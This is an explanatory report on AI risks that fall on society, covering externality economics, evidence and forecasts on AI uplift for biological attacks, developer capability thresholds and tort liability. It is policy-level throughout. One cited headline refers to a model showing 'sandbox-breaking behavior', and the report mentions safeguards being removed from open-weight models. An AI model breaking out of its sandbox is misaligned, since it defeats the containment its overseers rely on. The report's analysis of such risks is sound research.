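# AI risks that fall on society rather than on the developer, and what they change in risk management

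## What does it mean for a risk to fall on society rather than on the developer?

An AI company can lose money when its servers fail and customers leave, or when a court orders it to pay damages. Other harms from the same product fall mostly on people who never dealt with the company. If a terrorist used an AI model to help make a biological weapon, the victims would be strangers to the developer, and the developer would not bear most of the loss. Economists call such a loss an externality. Externalities matter for AI because companies largely decide for themselves how much to spend on safety, and they most readily consider the losses they expect to pay for. The problem is most serious for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

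### Costs that the price leaves out

Externalities are "famously hard to define" (Banzhaf, 2020), but an externality is roughly an effect, good or bad, on third parties, who had no part in the transaction or decision that produced it. For AI, a third party is anyone other than the developer and its customers.

The standard account comes from the British economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Pigou looked for cases where an investment's return to the investor differs from its return to society as a whole. One of his examples is factory smoke in large towns. It damaged buildings and vegetables and made residents pay more for laundry, cleaning and artificial light, but nobody charged the factories for this.

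In a hypothetical example, a factory spends £80 to make a ton of steel and sells it for £90, and the smoke from that ton does £15 of damage in the town. The private cost is the £80 the factory pays, while the social cost is £95 because it also includes the damage to the town. The factory gains £10 by making the steel and the town loses £15, so together they are £5 worse off.

Pigou pointed out that better contracts between the factory and its customers would not help, because the injured people are not parties to those contracts. But the state can tax the activity. In the version that became standard, the tax equals the damage done to outsiders. A tax of £15 a ton raises the factory's own cost to £95, so it either stops making that ton or finds a cheaper way to avoid the tax. If a filter costing £6 a ton removes the smoke, and the tax with it, steel costs £86 and still earns a profit. The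 tax has then internalised the damage, meaning that the party that creates the cost now bears it and takes it into account. A court that made the factory compensate the town would have much the same effect on its decisions.

### Why the victims cannot bargain

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, thought this remedy was often the wrong one. He argued that harm of this kind is reciprocal. A confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door, but silencing it harms the confectioner, so we should ask which harm is more serious. Neighbours may also settle the matter without a tax. In Coase's example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy three more tons of crops, worth $3. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs the rancher $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and a rancher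 who keeps the third steer gives up that money. Either way, the rancher keeps the third steer only if it is worth more than $3 after its other costs. The law affects which neighbour ends up richer but not the size of the herd.

All this assumes that bargaining is free, which Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Coase accepted that government regulation might do better when smoke reaches a vast number of people, but he added that regulation is also costly and that the cost will often exceed the gain.

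For a future biological attack, the bargain fails at the start because it would have to be made before the attack, when neither the developer nor the victims know who the victims will be. The farmer knows about the rancher next door, but here the attacker has yet to choose a target. A bargain would have to include every possible victim, which for a contagious disease means nearly everyone alive. Each of them would gain from stronger safeguards whether or not they had helped pay for them, so each has a reason to let others pay. Even if they raised the money, few of them could tell whether the developer had kept its side of the bargain.

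### Who creates the risk, who can reduce it and who suffers it

Much ordinary business risk is simpler because the same party creates the risk, can reduce it, and bears the loss. A wholesaler who stores paint in a warehouse can install sprinklers and will lose the stock if the place burns down, so nobody needs to design an incentive for the wholesaler. With AI, different parties can hold these roles, and how far the roles are separated varies a good deal from one risk to the next.

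| Case | Who creates the risk | Who can reduce it | Who suffers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service outage | The developer | The developer | The developer and its customers |
| Copyright suit | The developer | The developer | Rights holders at first; the developer if it loses |
| Chatbot that harms its own user | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer; to some extent the user and people close to them | The user and their family; the developer if they sue |
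| Biological attack aided by a model | The attacker, with help from the developer's product | The developer, firms that make DNA to order, governments | Almost entirely strangers |

The outage most resembles the warehouse case. ChatGPT had disruptions on 30 November and 1 December 2026, and the one on 30 November lasted about an hour, according to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*. Customers lose working time during an outage, but they notice it at once, have a contract with OpenAI, and can pay another provider instead.

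The copyright suit is a less obvious case, because a lawsuit can shift a loss from third parties to the developer. If a developer trains a model on books without permission, any loss falls first on the writers, who are third parties. If they sue and win, the developer bears the loss instead. This is possible because the writers are alive, can recognise their own books and know whom to sue.

A user harmed by a chatbot is a customer and so, strictly speaking, not a third party. In principle, the price of the service could reflect the danger if users knew of it when they signed up, but mostly they don't. Still, the user or their family knows which company made the product and can bring a claim.

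In the biological case, the attacker supplies the intent and the developer contributes uplift, the ability to do harm that a model adds to what a person could do without it. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy that sorts risks to society by whose actions lead to them, has one type for criminal weaponisation and another for harms that nobody in particular is responsible for. Its example of the second is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market. So several parties can share the role of creator, and sometimes it doesn't clearly belong to anyone.

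In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about roles much like these in late 2025. Over three anonymous rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. For each of 24 AI risks, they rated how vulnerable different groups were and how responsible each group was for addressing the risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Across nearly all the risks, AI users and the affected public had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5. The affected public mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility, while developers of general-purpose models scored 4 or 5. The answers show a fairly clear separation between those who can act and those who get hurt, although they are opinions, and the responsibility rating combines how far a group causes the harm, how able it is to prevent it, and whether it ought to take the lead.

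### A difference of degree

None of the four cases falls wholly on the developer or wholly on society. An outage also delays the customers' own clients, who have no contract with the developer. A biological attack could bring the developer lawsuits, new regulation and lost business. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed typically rated developers' vulnerability at 3 or 4. Saeri and colleagues attribute this to liability, reputation and regulatory action rather than to the direct harms that users and the public suffer. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones, so how exposed developers are is one of the less settled questions.

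Developers also live in the society that they put at risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would strike every competitor alike, and contrasts this with the conventional externality, where all the harm falls on a third party. A pandemic would fall between these two cases. It could kill a developer's staff and ruin its shareholders, but an executive's fear of dying in it reflects the risk to only one of the many lives that could be lost.

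Whether a developer has a financial reason to reduce a risk therefore depends on how much of the loss it expects to bear. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard is worth $100 million a year to society, ten times what it costs. A developer that expected to bear 1% of the loss would value it at $1 million a year and, on financial grounds alone, would not buy it. The developer would buy it if it expected to bear more than 10% of the loss.

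A company can even be cautious and still fall short. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms that deploy AI agents, systems that act on a firm's behalf and that an intruder might take over. Fear of its own losses can lead such a firm to use less AI than it would in a world without breaches. Society's interest, in the model, is

$$W = \pi - e \cdot p \cdot L,$$

where $\pi$ is the firm's own payoff, $p$ the probability of a breach, $L$ the loss, and $e$ the extent to which the loss falls on outsiders. The firm maximises $\pi$ and ignores the rest, so it may still deploy more than is best for society. Evidence that a developer holds back some products or pays for some safeguards does not, on this reasoning, show that it does enough.

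In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei gives a real figure to compare with the invented ones. He writes that the filters his company, Anthropic, uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. He adds that not every competitor had such filters, and nothing required those that did to keep them. He calls this a "classic negative externalities problem" that no single company can solve voluntarily. Amodei is not neutral, since Anthropic would gain if its rivals had to bear the same expense, but his argument does not depend on his motives.

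### Murray's argument about risk management

*AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, April 2025), by the risk management specialist Malcolm Murray, gives four traits that set AI risk apart: it changes fast, usually involves an adversary, is broad, and is a risk to society. Murray, whom the publisher lists as head of research at SaferAI, argues that most risk management techniques evolved to protect a specific entity, such as a person or a company, whereas some of the most important AI risks are externalities, such as a terrorist with a bioweapon. For such risks, he suggests learning from environmental risk management.

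Murray's short commentary makes its claim about "most" techniques without surveying them. The separation of roles is also not unique to AI. Saeri and colleagues note that the public is also the most vulnerable party when aircraft crash, medicines have side effects or reactors melt down, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for prevention. In those industries, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability close much of the gap, but Saeri and colleagues judge comparable mechanisms for AI to be "nascent or absent". The lack of mature mechanisms, more than the separation of roles, seems to be what is unusual about AI. Murray doubts that nuclear power offers many lessons for AI, because nuclear technology changes slowly, but it is one of the closer parallels in terms of who gets hurt.

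### Diffuse harm, large harm and outside benefits

People often describe harm to society as "diffuse". A diffuse harm is spread over many people, but it isn't necessarily large. If a faulty AI system overcharged 100 million people by one cent each, the harm would be very diffuse and total $1 million. An attack confined to one town could do far more damage while falling on a few thousand people. A pandemic would be both diffuse and large. A fake intimate image of a real person made with AI, an example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), harms one victim, but that harm is still an externality. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists catastrophic misuse with carbon emissions, electronic waste and misinformation, which is correct as economics, but these harms differ greatly in size and in how widely they are spread.

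These kinds of harm weaken a developer's incentives in different ways. Nobody sues over one cent, so a developer may pay nothing for a diffuse harm even if it could easily cover the damages. The families of people killed in an attack have every reason to sue, so the problem there is more likely to be that the damages exceed what the company owns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds harms that are delayed or hard to trace to their source. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that an externality "can be internalised only if it can be traced to an actor." After a biological attack, investigators would have to establish whether the attacker had used a model, which one, and what difference it had made.

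AI has outside benefits too. Pigou thought scientific research was the most important example of an uncompensated service to others. A model that helped researchers develop a vaccine would benefit many people who had never paid the developer. An externality alone therefore does not show that there is too much AI. One would have to weigh the outside harms against the outside benefits. Coase's point about reciprocity applies here too, since a filter that stops an attacker may also block an honest biologist.

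The case that there is too little safety is stronger. Pigou listed the prevention of factory smoke among investments that benefit society more than the investor. A developer's safeguards against misuse are another example. The developer pays for them but strangers receive most of the protection, so a company that considers only its own returns will tend to invest too little in them, even if every model it sells benefits society overall.

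## How likely and how large is the harm from an AI-assisted biological attack?

The value to society of a safeguard against misuse depends on how likely an attack is, how much AI adds to that likelihood, and how much damage would follow. Nobody can measure these directly, so the evidence comes from experiments with volunteers, developers' tests of their own models, and surveys of forecasters. In the surveys, the median estimate of the yearly probability of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people is roughly 0.2% to 0.3%. It rises to around 1% or more when forecasters suppose that AI gives much better help than it did in 2025.

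### The steps between intent and harm

An attacker has to form a plan, obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent, and release it in a way that causes disease health services fail to contain. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can help most directly with planning, explanation and troubleshooting. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, contrasts this with hacking. A model can find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it entirely on a computer, but biological harm requires someone to do physical work. SecureBio therefore expects the danger to grow gradually, with no single clear line between safe and dangerous models.

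Other people can interrupt the attack. Firms that make DNA to order can refuse a customer, laboratories can control who uses their equipment, and police may notice the preparations. After a release, hospitals and public health agencies can limit the damage. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining limits on access, screening of precursors, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response.

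A crude formula shows why a model's effect on one step doesn't settle its effect on the whole:

$$P \approx N \cdot q_1 \cdot q_2 \cdot q_3 \cdot q_4$$

Here $P$ is the yearly probability of a successful attack (when it is small), $N$ is the number of people who seriously try, and the four $q$ terms are their chances of getting through planning, acquisition, production and release. A model that doubles only the chance of success at production doubles $P$. If it doubles the first three chances, $P$ rises eightfold. A model could also raise $N$, since more people may try if success looks achievable. In practice the steps are less separate than this, and most experiments measure only one or two of these terms.

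### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on laboratory work, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

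The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The assessors did not know which participants had used a model.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This shows no sign of uplift, but nine successes are too few to be strong evidence against it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance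 of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models helped slightly. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

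The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn most students into competent virus builders in eight weeks, but a modest effect is still quite possible. The participants' job was easier than an attacker's in that the researchers supplied the materials and split the work into separate tasks, but harder in that they worked four hours a day, could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because the models have since changed.

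### Why later models may help more

Some readers took the trial as proof that the obstacle is hands-on skill, which a chatbot cannot supply. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested this interpretation against the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right components at a computer and then assemble them by hand. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right components but only 12 had finished the task, so the assembly seemed to be the problem.

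The notebooks, however, show that many people had requested the right components along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models' advice at this stage was often wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

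This is good evidence that the models' limitations were part of what held novices back, but it doesn't show how many novices would succeed today. The 29 who chose correctly may have been more capable than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group. Testing a new model on old questions also doesn't show how well a new group of people would do with it.

Tests at a computer show larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, novices worked on eight sets of biology problems for up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, and that the tasks required no laboratory work. Both points are fair, although a rise from 5% to 17%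 would matter a great deal if it carried over to producing a weapon.

It is still unclear whether knowledge gained from AI carries over to practical skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge from what it calls real uplift, an unskilled person's practical ability in the laboratory. Its experiment had only ten participants and found no statistically significant effect, though the results tended to favour the models. Repeating the larger trial with 2026 models would be more informative than any of these studies.

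### Experts rather than novices

Even a perfect trial of novices would miss the risk from experts who use AI. A trained biologist knows which questions to ask, can often recognise a wrong answer and already has the manual skills. A model that doesn't help a student might still save a biologist months of work, or fill a gap in their knowledge of a related field. Experts are therefore likely to benefit first, so testing only novices would give a late warning.

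According to the article *Bio hazards*, Anthropic has found that its models help PhD-level experts work much faster and write better protocols for complex virology experiments. In one of the company's trials, experts with a model scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully viable. The experts in that trial only wrote plans, and nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of experts doing the lab work.

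The counterargument is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if they could. A population of 300 million would include 300 such people, while 200,000 biologists with doctorates would include, on average, 0.2. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same risk. The ratio could be that high, because a novice's chance of completing every step may be close to zero. Expert attackers are rare, but the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

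### Where developers place their current models

Developers test for both kinds of user. Anthropic's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons capabilities. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon.

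Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a September report on the model's testing, describes how the company applied these definitions. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for a notable score. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic is not fully confident that the model has CB-1 capabilities but treats it as though it does.

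For CB-2, Anthropic relied more on people's judgment. Biologists who tried to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist. In an exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease, graders could not reliably tell teams of general biologists from teams with specialists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, because it rarely produces new ideas, judges strategy poorly and makes mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch.

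The margin below that threshold seems thin. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic called the same conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The less capable Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also count as CB-1 models. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, wants new tests for CB-2 and independent assessment.

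OpenAI has two similar levels. "High" covers meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and "Critical" includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The company first applied the High level in biology to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could help novices that much.

These ratings describe what a model can do without its safeguards, but most users get a model with safeguards in place. Anthropic sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 to the general public as Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos. Such controls are much less effective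 for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters, run them outside the developer's control and remove the safeguards.

### The case for doubt

Besides one inconclusive trial, another reason to doubt that AI will lead to biological terrorism is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing and struggle to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University professor who recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, points out in *Bio hazards* that a user who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. This fits Hong and colleagues' results. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

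The historical record also partly supports the doubters. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks failed, and it killed people with a chemical weapon instead. Most terrorists have chosen guns and explosives, which are simpler and more predictable, and better advice about biology might not change that. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, which takes the danger seriously, acknowledges that there is no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen.

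Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial offers some support for this. Researchers had expected beginners to find cell culture hard because it depends on practised technique, but more than half of the participants managed it without AI.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument weakens as models make fewer mistakes, but it still has some merit. Anthropic's testers still found guessed figures and quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them into later steps. The doubters' case therefore seems well supported for an untrained person working alone with the models of 2025. It applies less to a trained person with a better model, since the failures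 of the 1990s happened without AI help.

### What forecasters expect

Biological attacks have been too rare for anyone to calculate the risk from past frequencies. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, instead relies on estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to exceed human performance on that test until after 2030, but a model had already done so. The experts thought that safeguards on models, combined with mandatory screening of DNA orders, would remove most of the added risk.

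The institute has since run a second survey, this time about the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists overestimated the most, with a median of 40%.

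After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. In that scenario, the median forecast rose to 0.7%.

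*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the narrower risk from a lone attacker. It assumes that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helps them plan an attack.

| Source | Event | Yearly probability | If AI helps more |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | Human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
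| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3%, then 0.2% after the trial | 0.7% |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% |

The first column of probabilities shows what people expected before supposing any further improvement in AI, so it is not a forecast for a world without AI. "Human-caused" in Parry and colleagues' survey also includes accidents, such as laboratory leaks. That may be one reason respondents only about doubled their estimate of the risk when they supposed a fivefold advantage in the laboratory, since better chatbots for novices do little to change the chance of a leak. The other reason is that production is only one step in an attack.

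The forecasts behind these medians also vary widely. In Parry and colleagues' first round, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. People may also overstate how much they would change their forecasts if a hypothetical came true. The experts in the 2025 study gave 1.5% when asked to suppose, among other things, that AI had succeeded on the virology test. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel after a model had passed that test, the median was still 0.3%. The two panels and questions differ too much for a strict comparison. Still, the conditional figures are better evidence that forecasters expect AI to raise the risk than of how much it will.

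### The size of the loss

A biological attack can kill very few people, as the anthrax letters did, or it could cause a pandemic. COVID-19, whatever its origin, gives a measure of what a pandemic could cost. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) estimates the cost to the United States alone at about $16 trillion, or roughly 90% of a year's national output. Lost output makes up $7.6 trillion. The rest is a money value for harm to people: $4.4 trillion for early deaths, $2.6 trillion for lasting damage to survivors' health and $1.6 trillion for worse mental health.

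Cutler and Summers wrote in October 2020, so their figure is a projection. They assumed about 625,000 American deaths, but the actual toll later passed one million. More than half of their total is losses that don't appear in financial accounts, and the total depends on the value assigned to a life. But leaving those losses out would understate the harm of a pandemic, mainly by ignoring the people who died or fell ill.

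*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that a rise in the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, a loss of about $100 billion. Dividing the deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The expected loss is large because an epidemic would kill so many people, even though most years would pass without one.

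Parry and colleagues' figures allow a similar calculation. If better models raised the yearly probability of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%, the added expected loss would be $4 billion a year for outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, and $64 billion a year for outbreaks that cost as much as Cutler and Summers estimated for COVID-19. Even the lower figure could justify substantial spending on safeguards, if they work.

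## Would a court make the developer pay the victims?

Suppose an attacker spreads a disease made with an AI model's help, and a victim's widow sues the model's developer. If she and every other victim could recover all their losses, the developer would bear the cost of the attack and have good reason to prevent it. Their claims would fall under tort law, the law on compensation for injuries. In the United States, they would most likely allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and such a claim could plausibly reach a jury. But the widow would struggle to prove that the attack would not have succeeded without the model, and no American court seems to have decided yet whether an AI developer must compensate a stranger harmed by a user's crime.

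### A duty to strangers

The widow can sue the developer even though she has no contract with it. A company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). RAND's 2024 primer, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, therefore covers both large-scale harm that models cause themselves and large-scale harm that people use them to cause.

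The duty mainly covers injury to people and damage to property. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), it applies to purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. A restaurant that lost its customers in a pandemic would therefore usually have no claim. Nearly half of Cutler and Summers' estimate for COVID-19 was lost output, so the public would still bear much of the cost of a pandemic even if the widow won her case.

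Judges can also rule that no duty exists in a whole class of cases. They have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences. But one precedent is close to the widow's case. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, and his widow sued the US government for failing to secure the anthrax in its laboratory. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that whoever keeps such material has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. This precedent would help victims more against a developer that let thieves copy a dangerous model than against one that sold a useful service to millions of people, one of whom was a terrorist.

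### What reasonable care requires

Next the widow must show that the developer was careless. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for this in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

$$B < P \cdot L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm that it would remove, and $L$ the size of the loss. For the safeguard in the earlier example, $B$ is $10 million a year and $P \cdot L$ is $100 million, so leaving it out would be negligent. The formula includes strangers' losses in full, so negligence law can in principle correct the externality.

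Juries rarely make this calculation. Courts instruct them in general terms to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and much depends on what other companies do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety practice as strong evidence of negligence, while obeying regulations is usually not enough to escape liability. Anthropic's biology filters could therefore help someone suing a competitor that has none.

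A developer's own tests may help its defense by showing diligence, or help the victims by showing that it knew of a danger and released the model anyway. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for risks and disclosing them. If a skilled attacker gets past good safeguards, the developer may not have been careless, and in that case the victims get nothing from the developer, however large their losses.

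### Would the attack have happened anyway?

The widow must also prove factual cause, meaning that her husband would probably have lived if the developer had taken proper care. To do so, she has to know which model the attacker used. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may have records of the conversations, but an attacker could use several models or false accounts.

Even a complete record might not settle whether the attacker would have managed without the model. Suppose that the model raises an attacker's chance of success from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and that anyone who could succeed without it could also succeed with it. Among the successful attackers who used the model, the share who needed it is

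$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}=1-\frac{1}{R},$$

where $R=p_1/p_0$. This share exceeds one half only if the model more than doubles the chance of success. Some American courts have used the same doubling test in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals.

Hong and colleagues estimate an improvement of about 1.4 times for novices on a typical task. If that held for a whole attack, the model would have been necessary in only 29% of successes, too few for the widow to win on statistics alone. If a model doubled the chances at three separate steps, $R$ would be 8 and the model would have been necessary in 87.5% of successes. So this part of the claim should become easier to prove if models become more helpful to attackers. An average is weak evidence about one person, though, and a chat log might show that an attacker was stuck for weeks until the model found the mistake.

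The developer's carelessness must also have caused the harm. If victims complain that a filter was missing, the developer can reply that the attacker would have used a competitor's model instead. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that victims will often fail to prove causation, because nobody can trace how more testing would have changed an opaque model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan thinks this underestimates the courts, which often relax the rules of proof when a defendant has clearly been careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a lung disease after doctors mistakenly prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it.

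Courts have even let victims recover damages when they could not identify whose product had harmed them. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES recover from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. This approach fits AI poorly because models, unlike the interchangeable DES pills, differ in what they can do and in how well their developers guard them.

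### When a crime breaks the chain

A deliberate crime sometimes breaks the chain of legal cause between carelessness and harm. Courts now tend to ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the misuse, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, adds that a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct negligent. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room is not excused if the stranger steals from the guest, because the risk of theft is the reason for guarding keys.

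The same reasoning supports the widow's claim. Developers install biology filters because someone might use a model to make a weapon. A company whose safety framework describes that danger would find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

But courts don't apply the idea consistently. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair, and that states differ over whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings. Judges have also limited liability because the total would be enormous, so the scale of a pandemic might weaken the victims' claims.

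These uncertainties compound. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators identify the model after half of all attacks, that victims prove factual cause in half of those cases, and that in half of the cases where they do, they also persuade the court that the crime did not break the chain of causation. If damages cover half of the total loss, a careless developer would expect to pay about 6% of it. The safeguard in the earlier example would pay for itself only at 10%, and the 6% figure assumes that the company could pay whatever the court ordered.

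### The cases now in court

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the best-known ruling on harm from a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit over her son's suicide go ahead. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle that suit and four related ones. But the boy was himself a user, and the case did not involve a crime by someone else. Several newer suits do involve third parties.

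In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned the killer from ChatGPT without telling the police, and the killer had opened a second account (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California*, 2026). Plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that its safety team recommended a report to the police and that company leaders overruled it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). OpenAI's strategy chief rejects the suggestion that the people making these decisions don't prioritise safety. In September the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

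On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the release of the killer's chat logs, with advice on weapons redacted, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ruling doesn't decide whether OpenAI is liable. The families' lawyers went to California partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000 and often awards nothing to the relatives of children who are wrongfully killed. Where victims can sue therefore affects how much of the loss the developer pays for.

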